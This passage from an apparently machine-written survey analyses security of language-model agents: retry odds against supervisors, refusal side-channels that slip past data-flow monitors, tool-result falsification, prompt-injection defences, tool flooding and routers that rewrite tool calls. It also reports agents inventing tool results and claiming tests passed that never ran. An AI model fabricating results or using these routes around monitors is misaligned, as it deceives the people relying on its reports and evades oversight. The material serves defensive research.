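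Errors in translating a call into an event are more serious, because they break an assumption of the proof. Ordinary code makes the same mistake every time, so if it treats one way of writing the production database's address as the test database's, an attacker who discovers this can use it at will. A language model doing the translation might make such a mistake only once in 10,000 proposals, but an attacker can try many times.

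### Low failure rates and repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n = 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. To keep the chance over 100 attempts at 1 per cent, the designer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a 5 per cent success rate is not reassuring when a single success can expose credentials. At that rate, at least one success becomes more likely than not after 14 independent attempts.

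The 63 per cent figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If they are related, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds can be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, even though each attempt alone has a 1 per cent chance. Suppose one phrasing in 100 works and the model always responds to a given phrasing in the same way. An attacker who picks a phrasing at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of success. If there are only 100 phrasings and the attacker tries each once, success is certain.

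An adaptive attacker also learns from failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. In an idealised case, exactly one of 128 phrasings works, and each refusal lets the attacker rule out half of those that remain. The attacker will then succeed by the eighth attempt. The same phrasing may work on every other agent that uses the same model and harness, so the success rate across those agents can jump from under 1 per cent to nearly 100.

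Arunkumar and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks that alter an engine's sensor readings. The fixed attack added the same disturbance to every reading. The adaptive attacker knew each defence's threshold and searched for a disturbance that stayed below it. The table gives the share of healthy-engine readings for which the attack led to a false call for immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
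|---|---|---|
| Training the life-prediction model on attacked data | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Rejecting predictions with high uncertainty | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Rejecting readings that differ statistically from normal ones | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's check against the engine's own history | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical detector looked perfect until the attacker accounted for its threshold. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke eight published defences against prompt injection, succeeding more than 50 per cent of the time against each.

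To limit the risk from a series of attacks, a designer needs a limit on each attempt's chance of success, given everything the attacker has learned so far. If that chance never exceeds p, the formula above gives an upper bound on the risk from the series. Testing a fixed collection of attacks does not establish p. It also cannot easily distinguish a low success rate from zero, because even if the true rate is 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts will all fail about 5 per cent of the time.

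A fixed supervisor avoids the problem by making the probability zero. If it always refuses to deploy without an approval, no number of attempts will change the result, however the attempts are related. ConfGuard's validator similarly rejects any proposed urgency that differs from the rule's, so injected text alone cannot change the urgency of the maintenance that goes ahead. It let through none of 300 such injections, but Arunkumar and colleagues treat this as a test of their implementation, because the result follows from the design.

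### Refusals and retries

In classical supervisory control, a disabled event does not occur. When a supervisor refuses a language-model agent's action, the agent receives an error message and may propose the same action again. Gu and Zhu call this the replanning closed loop. In each round, either an outside event occurs, which adds nothing to a running total, or the agent proposes an action. A refused proposal adds 1 to the total and leaves the marking unchanged. An admitted proposal adds c, which the designer sets to 1 to count all calls to the model or to 0 to count only refusals. The expected total at the end of the run measures how much the supervisor hinders the agent.

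With this measure, the supervisor that refuses the fewest actions may hinder the agent most. Consider an agent that can finish its task directly or go through an optional step. It proposes the optional step with probability a and the direct route otherwise. After the optional step, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b, perhaps because of an injected instruction, and otherwise finishes. An action that the agent proposes with probability p takes 1/p proposals on average, so the expected numbers of calls are

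maximally permissive supervisor: 1 + a/(1 − b)

stricter supervisor that refuses the optional step: 1/(1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the permissive supervisor needs 51 calls on average and the stricter one needs two. The ratio of these averages grows without limit as b approaches 1. Both supervisors are safe because neither ever admits the forbidden action.

A limit on calls also limits the number of wasted calls, but tasks fail when they reach it. With a budget of 20 calls and the same probabilities, about 41 per cent of runs fail under the permissive supervisor and about one in a million under the stricter one. An attacker who cannot get a forbidden action through the harness may therefore still stop the agent from working.

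Gu and Zhu show how to find the supervisor with the lowest expected cost. Let J(M) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from marking M, and let Mₜ be the marking after action t. Starting from the maximally permissive supervisor, the harness refuses t exactly when

c + J(Mₜ) > 1 + J(M)

The left side is the cost of admitting t and continuing from there, and the right side is the cost of refusing t and waiting for another proposal.

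### The 43/60 threshold

Gu and Zhu apply this rule to the release agent, which must run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it requests a review. Each proposal has a 15 per cent chance of being unusable. While both checks remain, the agent proposes each with probability 0.425. If it has completed only the scan, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. If it has completed only the tests, however, it proposes a premature deployment with probability h and the scan with probability 1 − h.

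Suppose the harness allows either order. The first check takes 1/0.85 proposals on average. In half of the runs the tests come first, and the scan then takes another 1/(1 − h). In the other half the scan comes first, and the tests take another 1/0.85. The expected total is

1/0.85 + ½ · 1/(1 − h) + ½ · 1/0.85 = 30/17 + 1/(2(1 − h))

If the harness insists on the scan first, the agent never reaches the point where it makes premature requests. The scan takes 1/0.425 proposals and the tests take 1/0.85, which gives

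1/0.425 + 1/0.85 = 60/17

The stricter rule is cheaper when 1/(1 − h) > 60/17, which means h > 43/60, or about 0.717.

| Probability h of a premature request after the tests | Expected proposals, either order | Expected proposals, scan first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 43/60 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.98 | 26.8 | 3.5 |

The harness can enforce this order with one extra place that starts empty. The scan adds a mark to it and the tests remove one, so the tests cannot start first. This stricter rule helps only because it avoids the troublesome state. If the agent made premature requests equally often after either check, neither order would avoid them, and the best supervisor would allow both orders.

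The threshold depends on an estimate of the agent's behaviour, which may be wrong. A wrong estimate does not compromise safety, because the calculation only removes permissions from a supervisor that is already safe, but it can increase the number of calls needed. In the earlier example with the optional step, suppose that a is really 0.99 and b is 0.01, but the designer estimates them as 0.5 and 0.99. The calculation then selects the stricter supervisor, which needs 100 calls on average instead of two.

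The cost results also assume that after a refusal, the agent draws its next proposal from the same distribution. A real agent may instead learn from the error, repeat the same request indefinitely or give up. Gu and Zhu leave to future work a less restrictive model of the agent and a bound on the cost of a wrong estimate.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal gives the agent information, which an attacker who has influenced the agent may be able to extract. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an injected instruction that tells an agent to read the password file on a Linux computer. The harness refuses with "permission denied" rather than "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists. The agent then sends an email saying so. Because the email contains no data from any protected file, a monitor that tracks only returned data does not flag it.

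Chinaei defines this kind of leak by four conditions:

1. The harness denies an action.
2. A later action has an effect that someone outside can observe.
3. No returned data connects the two actions.
4. The later action would have been different without the denial, or if the agent had not observed it.

One refusal may reveal little, but an attacker can combine information from many. Ten probes that each produce a yes-or-no answer can distinguish up to 1,024 configurations of a system's files and permissions. The agent can also use a harmless tool, such as a calculator, to encode the answers before sending them.

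The release agent can leak information in a similar way. If the supervisor refuses to publish a completed and approved rollout, the agent can infer that a freeze is in force and that the company probably has an incident. The agent could then disclose an unannounced incident in a permitted message to a customer.

Chinaei's proposed monitor records each denied action in a graph, links it to the agent's next tool call, and refuses that call. The monitor cannot inspect the model's reasoning, so it adds the link whether or not the denial influenced the call. It blocked the password-file attack, which a simpler monitor missed. Chinaei built this single scenario to show the difference, so the result does not indicate how often the method works.

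This defence conflicts with replanning. A retry is the next call after a refusal, so the monitor would refuse it too. That refusal could then block the call after it. Chinaei acknowledges that harmless calls may trigger the monitor and suggests adjustable time windows as one refinement.

Gu and Zhu assume that the agent cannot see which actions the harness would currently permit, so an attacker must discover them one proposal at a time. Publishing the list of permitted actions would save retries, but it would also give the attacker that information immediately. Using the same error message for every refusal would hide whether a file is missing or protected, although the agent could still distinguish a refusal from a success.

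### Bounds that depend on probabilities

When exact enforcement is impossible, a designer may still be able to limit the average damage. One approach uses a Markov decision process, which specifies a system's states, the available actions and the probability of each next state after each action. To include an adversary on the observation channel, let B(s) be the set of observations it can deliver when the true state is s. A policy π gives the probability of each action after each observation, and the adversary's rule ν chooses an observation from B(s). If C is the total cost of a run, the designer looks for the policy that minimises

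max over ν of E[C | π, ν]

This is the expected loss under the worst attack that B allows. If a fixed policy depends only on the latest observation, the worst attack is the solution to an ordinary decision process, so standard methods can find it. Finding the best policy is harder because the agent cannot see the true state.

For the release agent, suppose again that a freeze follows 2 per cent of approvals and that the attacker can hide it. Let H be the loss from deploying during a freeze and D the loss from blocking a legitimate release. The average loss is 0.02H if the agent always deploys and 0.98D if it always blocks, so deploying is better if H is less than 49D. Choosing the better option limits the average loss only while the freeze rate stays at 2 per cent. An attacker who can cause an incident, or wait for one before submitting a malicious build, can make the true rate much higher.

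A monitor can also learn probabilities from recorded runs. Gu and Zhu describe ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues presented in 2026, as monitoring a learned Markov chain while the agent runs. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next state from the current one. From these, a program can calculate the chance u(s) of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state s:

u(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · u(s′), summed over every next state s′

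Here u is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state, so it is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe final ones. Suppose an agent without a harness has a prepared rollout during a freeze. In recorded runs, it publishes at the next step with probability 0.1, hands the release to a person with probability 0.1, and otherwise waits. Then u = 0.1 + 0.8u, so the chance of an unsafe release is 0.5. If an injected instruction raises the probability of publishing to 0.8 and lowers the probability of waiting to 0.1, the chance of an unsafe release rises to about 0.89. A monitor that still uses the old probabilities would calculate 0.5, so it would not intervene if its threshold were 0.6.

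ConfGuard limits several quantities separately. It starts with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. For one set of simulated engines, the interval extended about 28 cycles on either side of the predicted remaining life. The interval contains the true value at a chosen rate if the past and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. An attack breaks this assumption, so Arunkumar and colleagues do not rely on that rate during an attack.

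They use a physical fact instead. An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. ConfGuard's monitor compares each prediction with earlier ones for the same engine and calls a person if the change is too large. If the prediction passes, the language model planner chooses an action. The validator then compares the urgency of that action with the rule.

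The validator's behaviour depends partly on planner adherence, which is how often the model follows the rule when there is no text attack. An average adherence rate is not enough because a sensor attack changes which action the rule calls for, so Arunkumar and colleagues require a separate rate for each action. In their results, the planner departed from the rule in 41 per cent of ordinary queries. Under one sensor attack, where the false readings always called for immediate maintenance, it chose an inspection instead in 102 of 300 cases (34 per cent).

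Those departures happened to be safe. With instructions alone, the sensor attack led to a harmful decision in 54 per cent of the cases where harm was possible. Adding only the validator raised the rate to 88 per cent, because it rejected the inspections and made the planner follow the false readings. Adding only the history monitor lowered the rate to 8 per cent, and adding both lowered it to 12 per cent. A fixed supervisor with corrupted observations can therefore cause more harm than an unreliable model.

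Strict enforcement also has a benefit. When the validator allowed one retry, all 951 rejected answers across the tests came back with the action the rule required. Retries cut the share of ordinary decisions that the full system sent to a person from 46 per cent to 8 per cent.

| Method | What it bounds or estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process with altered observations | Expected cost under the worst attack in B | Correct probabilities for the system's transitions |
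| Learned Markov chain | Chance of reaching an unsafe state | Future runs resemble the recorded ones |
| ConfGuard's monitor, without an attack | Average share of an engine's readings that cause a false alarm | The full histories of past and new engines are exchangeable |
| ConfGuard's monitor, under a sensor attack | How far one undetected false reading can move the prediction | No particular distribution, but an honest stored history |
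| ConfGuard's planner adherence | How often the validator rejects the planner's answer under a sensor attack | No text attack, and a rate measured for this planner and each required action |

The false-alarm guarantee is an average, so some engines may have many more false alarms than others. Arunkumar and colleagues set a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which requires at least 19 complete engine histories for calibration. They measured a rate of 2.7 per cent across all readings from the test engines.

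The limit on a single false reading does not prevent a slow attack, because the monitor adds any slightly false prediction it accepts to the history it uses to judge the next one. An idealised attacker who moved the prediction a little at each step could cause a false alarm on 63.8 per cent of healthy readings, compared with 4.6 per cent for an attacker limited to one step.

### Supervisors that choose at random

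When observability under attack fails, Wakaiki and colleagues conjecture that the supervisor with the lowest worst-case probability of a mistake would choose at random between decisions, and that the best attacker would randomise too. They know of no efficient way to calculate such policies.

The example with two security logs shows why the conjecture is plausible. A supervisor that sees "grant access, exploit 1" cannot tell a legitimate user from an attacker who has erased an entry. Any fixed decision is wrong in one of these cases, and an adversary who knows the rule can choose that case. If the supervisor instead grants access with probability q, it errs with probability 1 − q for the legitimate user and q for the attacker. Choosing q = ½ lowers the worst-case probability of a mistake from 1 to ½.

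The gain is much smaller if one mistake is far worse than the other. Let wrongly granting access cost H and wrongly refusing it cost D. The worst-case expected cost is lowest when qH = (1 − q)D, which gives

q = D/(H + D)

If H = 99 and D = 1, the supervisor should grant access 1 per cent of the time. Its worst-case expected loss is then 0.99, compared with 1 if it always refuses.

Retries can remove even this small gain. If the supervisor makes a new random choice for each request, an attacker who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting access. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to choose once for each disputed case and keep that decision. It would also have to prevent the attacker from predicting or influencing the choice. This rules out a language model's own randomness, because the attacker's text can change the model's probabilities.

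## Experiments with falsified tool results

The theorems identify which false messages leave a supervisor without a safe decision, but not how often such messages will mislead a language model. Researchers measure this by falsifying what an agent receives in a controlled test and counting the wrong answers or actions that follow. In these tests, the adversary alters values, inserts text, or keeps a tool from reaching the agent.

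### Altered values

The false results in Tao and Yin's tests contain no instructions. Their proxy can attach a figure to the wrong store, rescale a total, reverse the sign of a change, swap the treatment and control groups, or supply an outdated description of a column. The agent has access to the original table, which has at most 12 rows, throughout the test.

A run succeeds if the final answer matches the one the original table supports. Tao and Yin ran their main test on 118 tasks with a GPT model and also compared three models on 34 of the numerical tasks. The table gives success with corrupted results first, then success on clean runs.

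| Model | LangGraph | smolagents | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% (clean 100%) | 62% (clean 97%) | 53% (clean 100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% (clean 100%) | 85% (clean 97%) | 82% (clean 100%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38% (clean 100%) | 53% (clean 62%) | 68% (clean 97%) |

The software framework around the model affected success about as much as the model did. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded nearly twice as often in smolagents as in LangGraph, although it had solved almost every clean task in both. Success also depended on the kind of falsehood. Averaged over all nine combinations, the success rate was 50 per cent when the proxy rescaled a total and 96 per cent when it swapped the meanings of two columns.

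### Second attempts and checks

One defence is to run the agent a second time and keep the second answer. Tao and Yin tested three versions of this defence on the 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Success with corrupted results | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 89% | 16.9 s |
| A second run that does not see the first answer | 100% | 35.9 s |
| A second run that checks the first answer | 90% | 33.6 s |
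| The same check, with a list of things to verify | 97% | 39.8 s |

The plain retry did best because the proxy corrupted only the first suitable result, like the adversary with a budget of one change. The second run therefore read clean data whether or not anyone had told the agent to check. The run that checked the first answer may have scored lower partly because of the automatic scoring. On a sample of 20 tasks, human judges accepted all of its answers, whereas the program had accepted 80 per cent.

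A further test on 24 tasks from three public tables isolated the effect of the data. Retries succeeded in all 48 runs and reviews of the first answer in 47 of 48 when the second attempt received clean data, but each failed in all 48 runs when the proxy corrupted every relevant value.

Tao and Yin then let the proxy corrupt each suitable result with a probability between 25 and 100 per cent. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the corrupted answer. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check also returned corrupted data. The agents had repeated a measurement through the same compromised channel, which gave them no independent evidence. The other 23 runs included at least one unmodified check, but an automatic comparison found the correct answer in only one of them, so these runs are weak evidence that agents ignore good data.

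### One field under the adversary's control

Kariyappa and colleagues limited their adversary to one text field or region of a tool result but gave it far more freedom in what to write. The attacker was a language model with up to ten attempts at each case. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning and that of any active defence, then revised its text. An attack succeeded if the agent took the attacker's target action.

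The 195 cases came from two benchmarks. VitaBench simulates deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings, and AgentDyn covers shopping, software repositories and daily life. Kariyappa and colleagues' defence, PIPES, uses a language model to screen each result before the agent reads it. The model receives a description of what each field should contain and who controls it, and flags text that goes beyond the field's purpose or contradicts a more trusted source. For example, a restaurant's tags may describe its food but not announce a new platform rating. PIPES then removes the whole flagged item.

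The table compares PIPES with three other defences. The action guardrail is a language model that reviews each proposed tool call. PromptArmor and DRIFT both remove suspected instructions from tool results, and DRIFT also checks calls against a plan with limited permissions. The figures are simple averages over the six groups of tasks, and ordinary performance means the score without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Gemma 4 31B | Ordinary performance, Gemma 4 31B | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary performance, GPT-5.6 Luna |
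|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Action guardrail | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

The guardrail was weakest on VitaBench, where between 29 and 50 per cent of attacks on Gemma still succeeded. If the agent believes that the attacker's restaurant has the best rating, ordering from it looks like what the user requested. PIPES avoids this problem by acting before the agent forms the belief, but it requires an extra model call for each screened result and a description of every tool's fields. Kariyappa and colleagues wrote the missing descriptions using the tools' documentation and sample data.

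These results do not apply to Tao and Yin's adversary. PIPES checks the format of numbers and other fixed-format values and then treats them as trusted. The VitaBench attacks excluded such fields because they give an attacker no room for persuasive text. An adversary who could change the rating itself from 3.9 to 4.9 would pass the format check. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and does not contradict anything more trusted.

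### A few replaced results

Yan and colleagues tested whether an adversary who could replace at most three results could make a team of agents fail. Their attacking model, Qwen3-8B, looks up records of earlier successful attacks and then decides whether the current result is worth changing. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the team eventually failed.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on teams of Qwen3-14B agents that wrote code, did research or used simulated websites. Across six benchmarks and three ways of organising the team, each benchmark's own score fell by 11.1 to 32.5 points. A hierarchy gave little protection. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the attack lowered the score by 25.4 points in a hierarchical team and 28.9 in a flat one.

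The choice of timing accounted for much of the attack's effect, as the scores below show. Each score is an average over the benchmarks in its group.

| Attacker | Code | Research | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 58.7 | 48.3 |
| Full attacker | 40.9 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Without the step that decides whether to attack | 49.9 | 47.2 | 32.9 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 55.2 | 51.0 | 36.9 |

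The adversary succeeded if the team failed in any way, which is easier than causing one chosen wrong action. The scores show that a few changes can stop a team from working, but not that three changes could get a particular broken build released. Yan and colleagues also ran five detectors based on language models and report that these consistently missed a high proportion of the altered results. They did not test signed tool results.

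### Inserted content

Most experiments on inserted content use injected instructions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that limits how much an agent can do in one task, whatever it has read. Before each task, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as the permitted email recipient or a maximum payment. It also selects a list of tools and typical activity levels from records of similar tasks. Ordinary code then checks every call. It blocks calls that break a stated limit or use an unlisted tool, and makes the agent reconsider if the number of calls or the amount of text becomes unusually large.

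On the benchmark DTap, which covers 14 kinds of work, RATION cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent. On three other benchmarks with GPT-4.1, it cut the rate from 46.8–62.5 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences. The following table includes Tool Filter, which restricts the available tools, and Twin Agent, which keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that acts. The token counts, which measure how much text the models read and wrote, come only from DTap's telecom tasks.

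| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 1.63 million |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.68 million |
| Twin Agent | 20.5% | 62.5% | 2.82 million |
| DRIFT | 29.2% | 67.5% | 2.95 million |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 2.17 million |

Tool Filter stopped more attacks than RATION but also kept the agent from doing most of its work. RATION preserved almost all of the agent's ordinary performance and used about a third more tokens.

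RATION's main weakness appeared when attackers adapted to it. Du and colleagues used two automated methods to revise attacks on the telecom tasks, drawing on knowledge of the defence and feedback from the agent. One, PAIR, prompts a language model for improved versions, and the other searches through many variants.

| Attack | No defence | RATION | RATION with restored tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
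| Fixed | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Adapted by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Adapted by PAIR | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Adapted by search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The successful adaptive attacks mainly exploited the tools' descriptions. RATION's threat model treats these descriptions as trusted, and the model that writes the limits assigns each one to a tool and argument based on the declared tool interfaces. Restoring the trusted descriptions before execution reduced the success rate of both automated attacks to 1.2 per cent, with little effect on task completion. This repair requires a clean copy of the descriptions, so it can undo later tampering but can't protect against a tool whose publisher wrote a deceptive description from the start.

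### A verifier that does not read the agent's messages

In *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent controls a simulated power grid and must take a series of actions to remove existing overloads on branches such as power lines. Before each action, a verifier tries it on a copy of the simulator and compares the resulting state with the original. The verifier admits the action only if no other branch becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5 per cent.

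Throughout the episode, the adversary can rewrite the agent's instructions and add text to everything the agent observes. It cannot alter the simulator or the verifier. False text, such as a report that all readings are normal, may deceive the agent, but the verifier still gets the overload data from the simulator.

Zhou and colleagues tested four attack configurations with the model Qwen3-14B, running each five times in each of three grid scenarios, for a total of 60 episodes. An attack succeeded if it left the grid worse off than doing nothing would have, or if the system reported a recovery while overloads remained. No attack succeeded, and the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from zero to 6 per cent.

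For n episodes without a success, the upper end of this type of interval, called a Wilson interval, is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Episodes, all without a success | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 15 (one attack configuration) | 20% |
| 60 (all four configurations) | 6% |
| 381 | 1% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

If the true success rate were 1 per cent, 60 independent episodes would produce no successes about 55 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 6 per cent, this would happen about 2 per cent of the time. The interval is also valid only if the episodes are independent samples of the attacks that matter. These episodes repeat a few attacks in a few scenarios with random sampling turned off, so they may provide less information than 60 independent ones. They also provide no information about the success rate of untested attacks.

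The stronger evidence is Zhou and colleagues' proof that, if the live system behaves like the copy, no sequence of admitted actions can overload a branch that was not already overloaded, whatever the model proposes. The proof allows existing overloads to grow by up to 5 per cent at each step. Over eight steps, the maximum in these tests, an overload could grow by about 48 per cent (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48).

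What the verifier compares also matters. If two branches each have an overload of 10, an action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 reduces the total but nearly doubles one of them. In 120 tests built around such actions, a verifier that compared only totals admitted 43, one that checked only for newly overloaded branches admitted 11, and one that applied the full rule admitted none.

Each check takes between 17.5 and 30 milliseconds, which is short compared with a call to the language model. The need for an accurate simulator with correct inputs is a greater burden. A real grid operator would learn the grid's state from sensors, and an adversary who controlled those sensors could falsify the data used by both the verifier and the agent. Two of the four configurations tried to delay the agent with useless steps, but the count of successful attacks excludes cases where the grid only stays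 overloaded.

### Suppressed tools and results

Some agents can choose from thousands of tools, too many to describe in the model's context. A search program therefore gives the model only the few whose descriptions best match the request. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) shows that an attacker can fill all of these places, and so hide the valid tools, by publishing tools with descriptions that resemble many likely requests. The attacker does not need to alter any existing tool or message.

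Jawad and Brunel's attack needs sample requests for the targeted tasks, but no access to the search program or the catalogue. They tested it on ten tasks in each of two catalogues, with 50 new requests per task. The search program returned five tools per request. In the larger catalogue, of 11,759 tools, adding an average of 145 tools kept every valid tool out of the results for 91 per cent of requests. The agents, built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, chose one of the attacker's tools for about 95 per cent of requests. Adding 200 untargeted tools had almost no effect.

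Jawad and Brunel then tested six defences against 100 added tools in the same catalogue, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | All valid tools hidden | Agent chose an attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Search by keywords as well as meaning | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removal of near-duplicate tools | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Preference for varied results | 40.2% | 74.6% |
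| Preference for publishers with a good reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher in the results | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The filter failed because the descriptions contained no instructions. The limit on tools per publisher worked best, but the test assumed that the attacker used one account. Jawad and Brunel note that a few more accounts would defeat the limit. It could also exclude useful tools from an honest publisher that offers many.

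Without a defence, the attack hid the valid tools more often than the agent chose a malicious one, so in at least 4.6 per cent of requests the agent saw only malicious tools and called none of them. Counting only calls to malicious tools would miss these cases, even though the attack still prevented the agent from doing the task.

ToolFlood suppresses tools before the agent calls them. These studies offer much less evidence about an adversary who suppresses a message later, such as by deleting a freeze report. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 tests in which they deleted a required field from a record, but they excluded all these tests from the scores because the deletion made the record malformed. Yan and colleagues let their adversary replace a result with almost anything and do not score deletions separately from other changes.

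Of the three operations, deletion of individual results is the least tested in this group of studies, even though the theory shows how much damage it can do. Experimenters who test deletion must keep a separate record of when an incident began, because an agent cannot notice the loss of an incident report that it never requested.

These studies also provide little direct evidence about replay and reordering. Tao and Yin's outdated column descriptions come closest to a replay. When agents received them, success averaged 65 per cent.

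### Attacks that never reach the agent

An agent can appear to resist an attack because it never encountered it. If an attack can succeed only after its content reaches the agent, then

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(success | exposure)

An overall attack success rate of 10 per cent could mean that all the agents saw the falsified content and one in ten were misled by it, or that one in ten saw it and all of those were misled. The overall rate measures the risk for a given set of tasks, while the success rate among agents that saw the content measures how well they resist it.

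Tao and Yin recorded how often the altered result reached the agent in their main test (the exposure rate). The last column below, calculated here from their figures, is the fall in success divided by the exposure rate. The calculation assumes that agents did as well as in the clean runs whenever the altered result did not reach them.

| Framework | Success, clean | Success, corrupted | Runs with exposure | Implied fall after exposure |
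|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% | 37 points |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% | 53 points |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% | 30 points |

The gap between smolagents and LangGraph grows from 7 points to 16 after this correction. The ranking still isn't fair, because each agent's choice of tools determines which tasks expose it to the attack, and some tasks may be harder than others. Kariyappa and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying a recorded run up to the altered result, so every attempt reached the agent. Their success rates therefore cover only cases where the agent was exposed, and would overstate the risk in a workload where agents seldom read the attacker's field.

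An experimenter can also change the correct answer by mistake. In one of Shahriyar and colleagues' examples, an agent has to pay the person named in an invoice. Adding a hostile note that asks for payment to someone else doesn't change whom the agent should pay. But if the experimenter changes the trusted name in the invoice, paying the new person is correct.

Shahriyar and colleagues scored 14,336 stored runs of four small models under different rules for deciding which tests count. One common rule accepts any edit that keeps the text close in meaning to the original, as measured by a language model. Under one version of that rule, Mistral-7B appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. Under a stricter rule, which required the payee and other essential facts to stay the same, only 26 tasks had a successful valid attack.

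Tao and Yin's design meets this requirement. If an experiment edited the source table instead of the report, the agent would have no evidence that anything was wrong, so the experiment would test whether the agent can read the table.

### Tool results that no tool returned

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that some agents reported results without calling any tool, even with no adversary involved. Across 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, the share of runs with invented results ranged from zero to 42.5 per cent. These figures are lower bounds because the method detects only clear cases.

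Much of the problem came from the software around the models, known as the harness. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. A release agent built this way could request a test run and report that the tests had passed when none had run. A harness that keeps its own record of completed calls could detect that the test result was missing and block the next step.

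An agent can look robust to corrupted tool calls because it makes few valid ones. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as a different city, so the tool returned a genuine result for the wrong request. In 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. Gemini-2.0-Flash showed no effect because it rarely made a tool call that could be corrupted. GPT-4o-mini showed none because most of its calls were already invalid. Among the runs in which the corrupted call worked normally, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

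The scoring method could hide these effects. Gurram mainly scored runs with a program that recalculated the correct tool result and compared the agent's calls and answer with it. On the same pairs of runs, a panel of language models that judged the final answers found an increase of only 2.5 points. The panel had only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and could not check whether a plausible temperature came from the tool. A simple text comparison showed a decrease of 3.2 points.

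Ordinary errors can cause unsafe actions as well as false answers. In some tests by Du and colleagues, a web address returned a "not found" error and nobody had planted hostile content. Undefended agents behaved unsafely in 83.3 per cent of these runs, for example by trying addresses the user had not asked for. The RATION defence reduced this to zero. However, all the reported percentages are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests a very small sample. Researchers who test an attack without matching runs that leave it out could mistake behaviour like this for the adversary's success.

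## Experiments and field measurements of rewritten commands

Most of the attacks tested so far changed what an agent read. A hostile API router can also change what the agent does by rewriting the model's tool calls. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents respond to rewritten calls. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often routers on the market rewrite them. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes Liu and colleagues' methods in more detail.

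A developer adds a router by entering its web address in place of the model provider's, often to save money or to reach several providers with one key. That router may forward requests to other routers. In one of Crosley's examples, a request passes through a reseller, an aggregator and a public routing service before it reaches the model provider. The developer chooses only the first, but any of the three can read and change the traffic.

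A model's response contains an explanation for people to read and structured fields that name a tool and supply its arguments. The agent acts on the fields. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent will run any correctly formatted call, because nothing ties the call to the model that supposedly produced it. If the model asks to run the tests, a router can substitute another command and leave the explanation unchanged.

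This adversary acts before an execution harness makes its decision, while the formal command-channel attacks described earlier act after it. A rewritten call looks the same to the harness as one proposed by a hijacked model, so the same checks apply, as long as the harness's own record does not depend on the router.

### Changes made after the model has answered

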